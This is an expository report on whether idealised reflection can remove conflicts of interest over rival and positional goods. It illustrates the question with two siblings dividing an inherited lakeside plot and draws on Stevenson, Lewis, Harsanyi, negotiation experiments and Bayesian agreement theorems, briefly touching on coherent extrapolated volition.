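# Conflicts of interest over scarce and positional goods, and whether idealised reflection can remove them

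## Conflicts of interest, scarce goods and the idea of idealised reflection

In ethics and bargaining theory, a conflict of interest arises when two or more people want things for themselves that they cannot all have. (In professional ethics, the phrase refers to divided loyalties, such as those of a judge or doctor.) Two candidates for one post have a conflict of interest, and so do two countries that claim the same island. Philosophers and economists have long wondered how much of this conflict comes from mistakes. Some quarrels arise because people are misinformed, angry or confused, and stop once everybody knows more and has calmed down. Others seem to continue even when nobody has made a mistake, because the people involved still cannot all have what they want.

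Idealised reflection is a thought experiment for separating conflicts that reflection would remove from those that would remain. We imagine that each person learns all the relevant facts, reasons without error and drops any wants they would disown, and then ask what each still wants. The parties will need some other way to settle any remaining conflict, such as a rule, a bargain or a coin toss.

### Ada and Ben

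Ada and her brother Ben have inherited a lakeside plot of land from their mother, and they can divide it in any proportion. They differ over four things.

1. A fact. Ada thinks that the well on the plot is polluted. Ben thinks the water is clean.
2. A point of morality. Their mother once promised Ben the end of the plot with the jetty, but never put it in her will. Ben thinks the promise binds the two of them. Ada, who has no use for a jetty, thinks the promise ended with their mother's life and that they should draw lots for the ends.
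3. Their interests. Each wants as much of the land as possible, Ada for an orchard and Ben for a house and garden.
4. Their standing. Each also wants to be the one with the larger part, however large or small that part is.

Wanting a lot of land is easy to confuse with wanting more than one's sibling, because on a plot of fixed size both desires lead to the same choices. If siblings Ada and Ben divide a plot of size *S* into shares *a* and *b*, then *a* + *b* = *S*, and Ada's lead over Ben is *a* − *b* = 2*a* − *S*. With *S* fixed, her lead grows exactly when her share grows.

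When *S* changes, Ada can get more land without getting the larger part. Suppose the plot measures 10,000 square metres, of which Ada has 5,500 and Ben has 4,500. A neighbour then gives them another 10,000, and they redraw the boundary so that Ada has 9,000 and Ben has 11,000. Ada has gained 3,500 square metres but no longer has the larger part, so she is better off if she wants land and worse off if she wants more than Ben.

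### Rival goods, positional goods and zero-sum situations

Economists call a good rival when one person's having or using it leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the example of a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it. A symphony is non-rival, since Sally's enjoyment of Bruckner's Ninth takes nothing from Bob's. Ada and Ben's land is rival, because a square metre under her apple trees cannot also hold his kitchen, but the view across the lake is non-rival, or nearly so.

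Whether a good is rival depends partly on people's tastes. Two people can usually watch the same film in the same cinema without loss to either, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who would be bothered by anyone else's presence. For him, the empty cinema is a rival good. Likewise, if Ben wants to look at the lake in solitude, Ada spoils it for him by standing on the shore, and they now compete over something both could have enjoyed. Reflection could therefore sometimes end a rivalry by changing what somebody wants, even if the supply of the good stays the same.

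A positional good, such as first place in a race, is one whose worth to its holder depends on how their holding compares with other people's. In *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, the philosopher Devon Cass (2023) uses the example of education to distinguish two kinds. A bachelor's degree helps someone find a job if the other applicants have less schooling, and helps much less if they have more. But this effect depends on hiring practices, and a society could weaken it by changing them (in an extreme case, by handing out jobs by lottery). Cass calls such goods position-sensitive. First place is position-defined, because it consists in coming ahead of everyone else, and no reform could remove the comparison and keep the good. The larger part of the lakeside plot is also position-defined, since one person can have it only if another has less.

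A good can be rival without being positional. If Ben eats a loaf of bread, Ada cannot eat it, but it feeds him equally well whether she has none or a full pantry. Cass makes the same point about food and shelter, which have value "regardless of what others have". Many goods have both a positional and a non-positional side. Money buys food, and it also buys whatever a person needs to avoid looking poor. Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while a day-labourer in the Europe of his day would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. So when two people fight over a rival good, one still has to find out which side of it they are fighting over. Ada's orchard, for example, needs a certain area of soil, and Ben's acreage makes no difference to how well her apples grow.

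A situation is zero-sum when every gain to one party is an equal loss to the others. A poker game among friends is zero-sum in money because the night's winnings and losses cancel out. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics defines a two-player game as zero-sum if the players' payoffs add to zero for every combination of moves. Their preferences are then exactly opposed, and "there is nothing for them to cooperate about".

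Very few disputes over scarce things leave the parties with nothing to cooperate about. Dividing a fixed plot is zero-sum in square metres, since each metre Ada gains is one that Ben loses, but it need not be zero-sum in what they care about. If Ada wants to grow apples, which do best on the slope, and Ben wants to build near the water, a boundary that gives her most of the slope and him most of the shore suits both better than a line that cuts each in half. They also both lose if they spend the value of the land on lawyers. However, Ada's lead over Ben, *a* − *b*, and his lead over her, *b* − *a*, add to zero whatever the size of the plot and wherever they draw the line. If each cared only about his or her lead, and valued every metre of it alike, they would have nothing to cooperate about.

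### Why philosophers appeal to idealised reflection

One reason to appeal to idealised reflection is to identify what people "really" want. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi imagines a man called Ron who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it is the best. B would do almost nothing for him. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. Harsanyi argues that ethics and welfare economics should go by the informed preference. This is appealing because it corrects Ron's belief about the medicines without telling him what to care about, since he already wants to get well.

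Many philosophers have held some version of this view about what is good for a person. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among them. He defends the view by arguing that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would enjoy it. Similarly, careful ice-cream tasters clean their palates between flavours so that their preferences are about the ice cream itself.

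David Enoch is among those who question why a person's wants should be idealised if those wants are what make things good for that person. In an argument that Sobel sets out and answers, Enoch compares idealisation to charging the battery in a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to improve.

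Donald Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, asks how far Harsanyi's correction of people's preferences should go. Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, but Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Hardly anyone objects to setting that want aside, because Jones wanted to go to Chicago only as a means. But suppose an adult's ambition to be an artist began with a childhood mistake about how to please her parents, and she now wants to be an artist for its own sake. Regan asks what good it would do her to get what she would have wanted after correction, when she doesn't want it. He adds that deliberation might replace wants she can satisfy with wants she cannot.

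Ben's wish to come out ahead of Ada may well have started in the same way, with a mistake he made at six about which child their mother preferred. His wish survives if reflection covers only the means people choose, but it might not if reflection also examines where their wants came from. Regan's objection matters less for predicting whether a conflict would survive reflection, because the prediction does not assume that reflective wants have any special authority. But anyone who proposes to act on those wants instead of people's actual ones needs to answer the objection.

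Philosophers also appeal to idealised reflection to predict agreement. Scientific disputes tend to fade as people gather evidence and get rid of bias, and some philosophers expect moral disputes to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) entry calls a moral disagreement "radical" only if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. Those who expect agreement argue that few disagreements are radical. People who differ over the death penalty, for instance, often hold different beliefs about its effects. They attribute other disputes to prejudice, lack of imagination or too little systematic thought. Derek Parfit added that secular moral reasoning is young, and that it is too early to conclude much from ethicists' failure to agree so far.

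*An Alternative to Relativism* calls the everyday version of this hope convergentism. This is the view that moral beliefs are true or false, that the true ones are true for everybody, and that everyone would arrive at them under ideal conditions. The paper also raises doubts about this view, since perhaps no amount of information and philosophy would make thoughtful people agree on whether the death penalty is wrong even where it deters, or whether it is wrong to eat animals that died instantly and painlessly.

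All of this concerns beliefs, so it applies directly to the well, and to the mother's promise if there is a truth about what the promise requires. It does not obviously apply to how much land Ada gets, because she and Ben could agree on every fact about the plot, including what each of them wants, and both still want the same hectare.

### The faults that reflection corrects

The simplest fault is factual error, as in the case of Ron's medicine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) has a similar case in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B.

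People can choose badly even when they have the facts right, because they reason poorly. In Yudkowsky's example, a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks, but would find and prefer a much simpler way after another week's thought. Similarly, Ada may be insisting on a straight boundary because she believes it gives her the most room for trees, when she would find a crooked one she likes better if she spent an afternoon with the map.

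Passing impulses are harder to handle, because the person does feel them. Harsanyi discusses a drug addict who decides after careful thought to give up the drug but seldom has the willpower to resist when the urge comes. If the addict seriously wants to stop, and shows it by seeking medical help, Harsanyi takes the considered decision to be his real preference. Harsanyi's theory of justice also leaves out choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The worry about freedom has some merit, since whoever decides which of a person's choices were made in excitement has a good deal of power over that person. Harsanyi's safeguard is to defer to the person's considered judgement, whatever it is. If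 the addict thinks it over carefully and decides that he is better off with the drug, that is his informed preference. Freud, in great pain in his last illness, refused strong painkillers because he preferred to think clearly, and Harsanyi's theory respects that choice too.

The last fault is having wants that one would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants on reflection. Harsanyi gives milder examples, such as the compulsive hand-washer and the person who has talked himself into a fashionable taste.

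Wanting land for oneself is not on this list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does include self-interest among the distorting factors, but as something that distorts moral beliefs, as when people resist a plausible moral view because it would put them in the wrong. Ben may be confident in the promise partly because he is fond of the jetty, and reflection should correct for that. The fondness itself would go only if Ben, thinking clearly, would rather not have it. The same holds for the wish to have the larger part. Ada might be ashamed of wanting to beat her brother, in which case reflection may remove the want, or she might think it over clearly and keep it.

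Yudkowsky uses "extrapolated volition" to mean what a person would want after idealised reflection. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes on which people's extrapolated volitions agree. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, suggests that nearly everyone might wish not to be turned into paperclips, while still differing about pizza toppings.

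Ada and Ben's dispute has some of each. They differ over the well, the promise, the amount of land and the larger part. Which of these four differences would idealised reflection end, and what should happen to the others?

This report first distinguishes conflicts of interest from disagreements, using the philosopher Charles Stevenson's distinction between opposed attitudes and opposed beliefs. It then covers the effects of better information and reasoning, and the harder question of whether fully reflective people would stop favouring themselves. The next part examines which goods would stay contested, both when resources are abundant and when people want status. The report then discusses CEV, the most ambitious attempt to act on reflective wishes, followed by older rules for dividing what several people want and the problems that fallback points, spite and threats cause for those rules.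 The conclusion returns to the lake and separates what reflection settles from what Ada and Ben have to decide in another way.

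## How to tell a conflict of interest from a disagreement

People often argue about what is good or fair when the real trouble is that they both want the same thing, so their words are a poor guide to what kind of dispute they are having. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson examined what people are doing when they call something good, and warned against modelling all disagreement on the kind that scientists have.

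In a disagreement in belief, A believes some claim and B disbelieves it. In what Stevenson called a disagreement in interest, A has a favourable interest in something, B has an unfavourable interest in it, and "neither is content to let the other's interest remain unchanged". "Interest" here covers any liking, wanting or approving, not just self-interest, a broad use that Stevenson took from Ralph Barton Perry. Someone who wants to close slaughterhouses has an interest in this sense even if she gains nothing from closing them. Stevenson later used a clearer name, "disagreement in attitude".

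### The cinema and the dole

In Stevenson's first example, A wants to spend the evening with B at the cinema, and B wants to go to the symphony. Neither has said anything false, but each is trying to persuade the other. A mentions that Garbo is on at the Bijou, and B replies that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. If B admires Garbo and didn't know about the film, learning about it may end the clash of attitudes, because attitudes often rest on beliefs.

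Sometimes no fact will settle a dispute. Stevenson imagines A and B arguing about whether a public dole would be good, even though they have found out everything that would follow from it. In one version of the case, A is sympathetic by nature and B is cold. In the other, A is poor and unemployed, and B is rich. In both versions, A may still call the dole good and B may still call it bad.

These are different kinds of dispute, although Stevenson's definition fits both. The sympathetic man wants the unemployed to have money, whoever they are, and would presumably still want this if he became rich. The poor man wants money for himself, and might lose interest in the dole if he inherited a fortune. He and the rich man both argue about what is good, perhaps sincerely, but assuming that the rich pay for the dole, they have a conflict of interest because they want the same money.

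So separating attitudes from beliefs isn't enough to separate conflicts of interest from moral disagreements. How one describes the sympathetic man and the cold man also depends on one's view of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement says that many philosophers think moral convictions are beliefs. On their view, two people who disagree about eating meat hold incompatible beliefs, just as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. Others, including Stevenson, think that moral convictions are more like desires, and that people disagree morally when their desires cannot all be satisfied. The entry adds that the two camps can largely agree on which disputes are typical moral disagreements. One can therefore sort most disputes without first settling what morality is.

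Stevenson thought that no rational method could settle a clash of attitudes that doesn't rest on beliefs, but that an emotional appeal could. A sympathetic man can describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that a cold man comes to feel as he does, and then they agree. But suppose a poor man makes a rich man feel exactly what he feels, which is "I want that money to be mine". The conflict remains, because the rich man already felt that way.

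### Two kings who want the same city

Immanuel Kant jokes about a pledge that Francis I of France is said to have made to the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both wanted Milan. Kant was arguing against the idea that the desire for happiness could serve as a moral law because everyone has it. He replied that this shared desire leads to the opposite of harmony, since each person wants his own happiness and other people's may get in the way.

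In one sense, the kings want exactly the same thing, and Lewis (1979) made that sense precise in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. One could also say that they don't share a wish, because Francis wants Francis to rule Milan and Charles wants Charles to.

Philosophers usually treat what someone believes or wants as a proposition, which Lewis understood as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways that things could be. He argued that propositions cannot capture everything we believe or want. In his example, two gods know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every true proposition. Lewis's explanation is that he would come to ascribe a property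 to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

Lewis thought wants work the same way. Suppose the gods like their world exactly as it is, and neither cares which god he is. If one then came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new want, but he still wouldn't want the world to be any different.

The object of a self-directed want, then, is a property that a person wants to have, such as being healthy, wealthy or wise, to use Lewis's examples. Francis and Charles want the same property, that of ruling Milan. Lewis discusses a parallel case about belief, which he takes from the philosopher John Perry. A madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Hume believed the same thing of himself, but Heimson is wrong because only Hume has the property that they both ascribe to themselves. Likewise, the two kings can have the same wish, and a treaty can grant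 it only to Charles.

People can share a self-directed want without being at odds. Two people who want to be healthy, for example, can both be healthy. If *P* is the property that both kings want, their wishes conflict exactly when *P*(Francis) and *P*(Charles) cannot both be true. Lewis compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to live somewhere nice, but two crusaders in the same world either both get their wish or both don't, whereas two snobs may be competing for the only house available.

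Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that Lewis's account doesn't fit every desire, because many of our desires rank outcomes in which we don't exist. A woman who wishes she had never been born, for instance, can hardly want a property for herself in the outcome she prefers. This is a problem for a theory of all desires, but it doesn't affect the Milan case, because each king must exist to rule the city.

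From the description "Francis wants Francis to rule Milan", we can tell what would have to happen for Francis to get his wish, which is enough to work out whether his wish and the other king's can both come true. But the description may not capture how Francis thinks of his wish. *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) stresses that, for Lewis, ascribing a property to oneself is a basic notion, different from ascribing a property to someone who happens to be oneself. Another of Perry's characters, an amnesiac called Lingens, is lost in a library and reads a biography of himself without realising it is his. He wants to find his way out, but might not care at all whether Lingens does.

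### Do the kings disagree?

Francis and Charles are plainly in conflict. It is less clear whether they disagree, and different definitions of disagreement give different answers.

One test for disagreement is whether two people's attitudes can both be satisfied. In his later work Stevenson said that conflicting beliefs cannot both be true and conflicting desires cannot both be satisfied, and he counted both as disagreements. By this test the kings disagree, since only one of them can rule Milan. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, object that the test counts too many conflicts as disagreements. Two badminton players both want to win, and only one can, but it would be odd to say that they disagree. If anything, they agree that winning is the aim. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021), in *Disagreement without belief*, make the same point about burglars after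 the same diamond and countries fighting over land, which is roughly the kings' situation.

Stevenson sometimes added that at least one party must have a motive for changing or questioning the other's attitude, which is close to his 1937 clause about not being content. This condition probably excludes the kings' case. Francis wants Charles's soldiers to leave Milan, and once they have left, he doesn't mind if Charles still wants the city. One could dispute this, since Francis would worry less if Charles lost interest. But the condition also excludes clear cases of disagreement, such as when someone disagrees with a dying relative about the afterlife but has no wish to change the relative's mind.

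A stricter test is whether each party thinks the other is mistaken. The kings need not think so, since each can regard the other as sensible for wanting Milan. If Francis also claims to have inherited the city and Charles denies it, they have a disagreement as well as a conflict of interest. A genealogist might settle the disagreement without stopping the war.

Shemmer and Bex-Priestley think this test is too strict, and they surveyed 200 people to find out how people ordinarily use the word "disagree". Respondents read a story about two friends, Buba and Kiki, whose community regards indecision as a terrible vice. Buba and Kiki have decided to spend the evening together, and both think a film and a restaurant would be equally good. To avoid dithering, Buba arbitrarily picks the film and Kiki arbitrarily picks the restaurant, and each then refuses to do anything else. After people who had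 misunderstood the story were excluded, 80% of respondents said Buba and Kiki disagreed, even though the two had the same view of the options. This is good evidence about how the English word is used, but weaker evidence about what reflection could do for Buba and Kiki, because neither has a mistaken opinion of the film or the restaurant to correct.

Their own test, which they first set out in the 2017 paper, has three conditions:

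1. A and B have different attitudes.
2. They share a project, and the project comes with standards for forming and keeping attitudes.
3. Given those standards, the difference between their attitudes implies that at least one of them has reason to change.

Suppose Andy plans to paint a fence red all over and Bianca plans to paint the same fence green. If they are painting it together, at least one of them has reason to change plans, so they disagree. If they are competing to cover more of the fence, neither has such a reason, so they don't disagree. The same test, whether at least one person has reason to change, also works for ordinary disputes about facts. Everyone who forms beliefs shares the project of getting them right, and when two beliefs conflict, at least one is false.

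By this test the kings don't disagree, as long as all they share is wanting Milan. If they had both sworn to keep the peace in Italy, their plans for Milan would interfere with something they were doing together, and they would disagree. But it is hard to decide which projects people share. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer leave open the possibility that nobody can opt out of the project of living together ethically. If so, the kings share that project and may disagree after all. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer also accept that judging whether people disagree partly involves judging what reasons they have. That may well be true, but it makes the test hard to use for sorting disputes, because people in a dispute often differ about what reasons they have.

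Allan Gibbard took another approach, which Bex-Priestley and Shemmer describe and criticise. He held that two people disagree in plan if they have incompatible plans for the same circumstances, and that each person's plans must cover the other's position as well as their own. On this account the kings agree, because Francis would also try to get Milan for himself if he were in Charles's position. The badminton players agree for the same reason.

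But suppose that one badminton player doesn't care about winning and would be happy to lose. Her plan for her own side of the net differs from her opponent's plan for it, yet they don't seem to disagree. Gibbard could reply that her circumstances include her not caring, so anyone in her position would plan to lose. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer object that if circumstances include everything in a person's head, it is unclear how two people could ever plan differently for them. They also ask why a difference in plans should count as a disagreement when neither plan obstructs the other. Gibbard answers that people learn how to live from one another, and so have reason to take other people's plans seriously. This answer works for friends who respect each other's judgement, but much less well for people who don't.

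Finlay (2014), in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, explains disagreement by the preferences people express when they speak. On his view, to say that someone ought to do something is roughly to say that doing it would make some goal more likely than any alternative would. In his example, Frank is felling a tree towards his neighbour's house in revenge for the poisoning of his dog. Dora tells him that he ought to stop, and he replies that he ought to carry on. Both statements may be true, each relative to its speaker's goal. Frank and Dora still disagree, because she has expressed a preference that he stop and he has expressed a preference that he continue.

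Finlay contrasts this with disagreements between people who share a goal. A kidnapper forces Angie to pick one of two six-chambered revolvers and fire it at her own head. One holds a single round and the other holds three, so Angie concludes she ought to use the first. Her fellow captive Bertie knows that five people have already fired that revolver and survived, without anyone spinning the cylinder in between. The next shot will kill her, so he tells her to use the other one. Angie and Bertie both want her to live, and she would change her mind at once if she knew what he knows, whereas Frank could know everything Dora knows and still go on sawing.

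On Finlay's account, the kings disagree if Francis says he ought to have Milan and Charles says he himself ought to have it, because in saying so they express preferences for incompatible outcomes. The account doesn't apply if they send armies without making such claims, since it concerns what people express by their assertions.

The kings' case therefore counts as a disagreement on some of these definitions but not on others, and there may be no single correct use of the word. To tell whether a dispute would survive reflection, it is most useful to ask whether anyone thinks anyone else is mistaken, because reflection works by correcting mistakes. Asking whether both people can get what they want shows whether anything will be left to settle once the mistakes are corrected.

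### Sorting a dispute in three steps

These two questions, together with Lewis's point about wants, suggest a simple procedure.

1. Replace "I", "me" and "mine" with names. "I want Milan" becomes "Francis wants Francis to have Milan".
2. Ask whether both people can get what they want.
3. Ask whether either thinks the other is wrong, either about a fact or about what anyone ought to do.

Two people have a conflict of interest if they cannot both get what they want for themselves, and a disagreement if one thinks the other is wrong. They can have both at once. Naming who would benefit helps show whether a person wants something for himself. In Stevenson's example, the poor man wants the poor man to have money, while the sympathetic man wants the unemployed to have it. The sympathetic man's clash with the cold man is a disagreement in attitude, even though they cannot both get their way.

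Ada and Ben's four differences come out as follows.

| Difference | With names in place of "I" | Can both get what they want? | Does either think the other wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The well | Ada believes that the well is polluted, and Ben believes that it is clean | Yes, if all they want is safe water | Yes | Disagreement in belief |
| The promise | Ben wants the heirs to keep their mother's promise, and Ada wants the heirs to draw lots | No | Yes | Moral disagreement, possibly mixed with a conflict of interest |
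| The amount of land | Ada wants Ada to have as much as possible, and Ben wants Ben to | No, on a plot of fixed size | No | Conflict of interest |
| The larger part | Ada wants Ada to have more than Ben, and Ben wants Ben to have more than Ada | No, on a plot of any size | No | Conflict of interest |

The promise is the hardest to classify, because Ben also likes the jetty. If he would be content with any end of the plot that had a jetty, they could build a second jetty and see whether he still brought up the promise.

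The shared-project test can help even when nobody is mistaken, as in the dispute over the amount of land. Ada and Ben have to agree on a boundary, and each has a different one in mind. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer would presumably say they disagree about where to draw it, as Andy and Bianca disagree about the fence. This gives at least one of them a reason to accept a different boundary, but neither has to admit being wrong about anything.

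### Mistaking interests for principles, and principles for interests

People can get the third step wrong in two ways. The first is to present an interest as a principle, often without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that self-interest distorts moral views. Suppose Ben says that whoever is going to live on the plot should have more of it. This sounds like a principle because it names no one. One can test it by swapping the roles and keeping everything else the same, so that Ada is building the house and Ben is planting the orchard. If Ben now thinks that trees need more room than people do, he was defending his own interest. One could similarly ask whether Stevenson's munitions maker, who declares that war is a good thing, would still say so if he made fishing boats and had been drafted.

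A similar sign is that the person changes principles whenever the old one stops serving their interests. Suppose Ada finds a letter in which their mother promised her the slope. If Ben only then starts to claim that promises expire when the person who made them dies, that suggests he never cared much about promises.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a principle as an interest. Ada might say that Ben only believes in the promise because he wants the jetty. He may well want it, but the promise could still bind them, and Ada has given no reason to think it doesn't. Swapping the roles helps here too. If Ben would have handed over the jetty without complaint had their mother promised it to Ada, then he holds a principle that happens to suit him. It would also count in his favour if he had kept such promises before when doing so was against his interests, or if neighbours with no stake in the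 land thought he was right.

On Lewis's theory, every want is a want to have some property. The crusader wants the property of living in a world without avoidable misery. Everyone else in that world would have it too, so he isn't asking for anything at their expense. The theory can still seem to support the dismissive mistake, because it implies that the crusader wants something for himself, and a cynic might conclude that he is as selfish as the snob.

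Swapping the roles is an imperfect test. People are bad at predicting what they would think in someone else's position, and they have a motive to predict that they would be consistent. A view can also change for good reasons. If the rich man lost his money and came to support the dole, he might be looking after himself, or he might have learned what it is like to be poor. To tell which, one could ask what he would think if he got his money back and remembered being without it. A view that stays the same can also be wrong. The cold man might oppose the dole even if he were starving, which would show that he holds his view sincerely, but the sympathetic man could still think he is wrong.

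## What better information and reasoning remove

*Getting to Yes* (1981), a negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury, made famous the story of two sisters who quarrel over an orange and cut it in half. One eats the flesh of her half and throws away the peel, while the other grates her peel for a cake and throws away the flesh. Each could have had twice as much of what she wanted if either had asked the other what the orange was for.

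Two sisters who quarrel over an orange can both get what they want if one needs only the flesh and the other only the peel. Their quarrel could be mistaken for a conflict of interest, because each wants the orange for herself and they cannot both have it. But each wants it only as a means to something else. So before concluding that two people cannot both get what they want, one has to ask why each of them wants it.

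Few real disputes are as easy to resolve as the sisters' dispute over the orange. *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability* distinguishes compatible interests, like the sisters', from directly opposed ones, where the parties can do no better than compromise. In between are disputes where people want opposite things on several issues but care about them to different degrees, so each can give way on the issues that matter less to them.

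Ada's and Ben's interests only partly conflict. Suppose their plot has 5,000 square metres of slope and 5,000 of shore. Ada values a square metre of slope at three points and a square metre of shore at one, and Ben values them the other way round. (The points rank outcomes for each person separately, and don't measure whether Ada is happier than Ben.) If they divide the slope and the shore equally, each gets 2,500 × 3 + 2,500 × 1 = 10,000 points. If Ada takes the slope and Ben takes the shore, each gets 15,000.

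Ada would still like some of the shore. She would gain one point for each metre she took and Ben would lose three, and learning more about apples won't change that. Economists call a division Pareto efficient if nobody can gain from changing it without somebody else losing. Better information can lead Ada and Ben to an efficient division, but many divisions are efficient, and Ada and Ben rank them in opposite orders.

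### Conflicts that people only imagine

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, ran two studies of how accurately negotiators judge the other side's interests. Most began by expecting the two sides' interests to be completely opposed. Many learned during the negotiation that both sides could gain, usually within the first few minutes, and those who learned this early earned more than those who learned it late.

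Thompson and Hastie also found what they called the incompatibility error. Sometimes both sides want the same thing on an issue but don't notice, and they settle for something that suits neither. This error seems to be unrelated to the more familiar "fixed-pie" assumption that whatever one side gains the other must lose, so correcting one may not correct the other.

In one of Thompson's simulations, pairs negotiated over eight issues. Both sides wanted the same outcome on two of them, but 39% of the pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Even the pairs who settled on their shared preference often believed that they had beaten the other side. Bazerman (2003) reports the 39% figure in *The Mythical Fixed Pie* and gives an example of how people miss a shared preference. A company wants to train its staff more so that they can do more kinds of work. The staff also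 want more training, because it would make their jobs safer, but they assume that management is against it and ask for less than they want.

The 39% measures how often people overlook a shared preference that an experimenter has planted, not how many disputes outside the laboratory contain one. But the error does not seem peculiar to one simulation. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found lose-lose agreements to be pervasive. They add that people sometimes accept the worse outcome even when they realise that their interests are compatible. Information isn't enough for these people, who also have to act sensibly on it.

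People also judge an offer by who makes it. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked two groups about the same arms-reduction proposal. Of those who heard it came from Gorbachev, 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union. Of those who believed it came from Reagan, 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union. The difference came from what people inferred from the name.

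Caring about the result may make such errors worse. In the experiments in *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to spot compatible interests. High involvement made partisan observers less accurate and neutral observers more accurate. Ada and Ben might therefore benefit from showing their plans to a friend who has no stake in the land. The results also suggest that giving people facts while they are still anxious to win is a poor approximation to idealised reflection.

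Bazerman grants that in some conflicts one side can gain only at the other's expense. His examples include athletic competitions, admission to academic programmes, some promotions, and haggling where price is the only issue. A runner who learns everything about her rival still cannot share first place with him unless they tie.

### When zero-sum beliefs are accurate

The same assumption is associated with people's political views. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,400 US residents about whether gains for one person or group tend to come at the expense of others. People who believed this more strongly were more likely to support government redistribution, affirmative action and more restrictive immigration policies. These positions don't all belong to one party, so the belief is distinct from being on the left or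 the right.

Chinoy and colleagues trace zero-sum thinking partly to experience, including how far people and their ancestors rose economically and whether their ancestors were enslaved. Younger Americans think in more zero-sum terms than older ones, which the researchers attribute to differences in economic growth during childhood. They therefore regard zero-sum thinking as a rational response to circumstances, according to the American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026). Someone who grew up where few people got richer may have been right about that place, in which case reflection has no error to correct. If they later move somewhere with more growth, they should update the belief, but whether they do depends partly on whom they meet.

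Gavrilets and Seabright (2025) modelled this process mathematically in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*. In their model, beliefs spread when they benefit the people who hold them. If people meet at random, accurate beliefs replace inaccurate ones, whether those overstate or understate conflict. But false beliefs can survive if people conform to those around them or mix mainly with others who think alike. Idealised reflection would remove those obstacles, and with them the false belief that a growing economy is a fixed pie. It would also correct someone who wrongly believed there was plenty for everybody, and that person might discover a conflict they hadn't known about.

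### Why shared evidence brings beliefs together

Two theorems show how far information could bring people's beliefs together if they used it perfectly. Both are about Bayesian reasoners, who assign a probability to each claim and revise it by the rules of probability when they learn something.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two reasoners who see the same complete and infinite sequence of evidence will come to agree in their predictions, provided that their starting beliefs are not dogmatic (as summarised in *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia 2026). Roughly, neither may give zero probability to something that the other thinks possible.

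Ada starts out 80% sure that the well is polluted, while Ben thinks the chance is 20%. They commission independent tests, each of which is right nine times out of ten whether the water is dirty or clean. Each positive result multiplies the odds of pollution by nine, so the first raises Ada's odds from 4:1 to 36:1, or about 97%, and Ben's from 1:4 to 9:4, or about 69%. After three positive results, both are more than 99% sure. If Ben had started with a probability of exactly zero, no number of positive results would have changed his mind.

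Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities and their later conclusions are common knowledge between them, those conclusions must be identical, even if the two have learned different things. Common knowledge means that each knows both conclusions, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The proof treats Ada's information as sorting the possible situations into groups. She can tell which group she is in, but not which situation within it. Let *M* be the smallest set of situations that Ada and Ben commonly know they are in. *M* is made up of whole groups of Ada's, and her probability for pollution must be the same number, *q*<sub>A</sub>, in each of them, because that probability is common knowledge. So the probability of pollution given *M* is *q*<sub>A</sub>. *M* is also made up of whole groups of Ben's, so by the same reasoning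 that probability is *q*<sub>B</sub>. Ada and Ben started with the same probabilities, so the probability of pollution given *M* is the same for both, and *q*<sub>A</sub> = *q*<sub>B</sub>.

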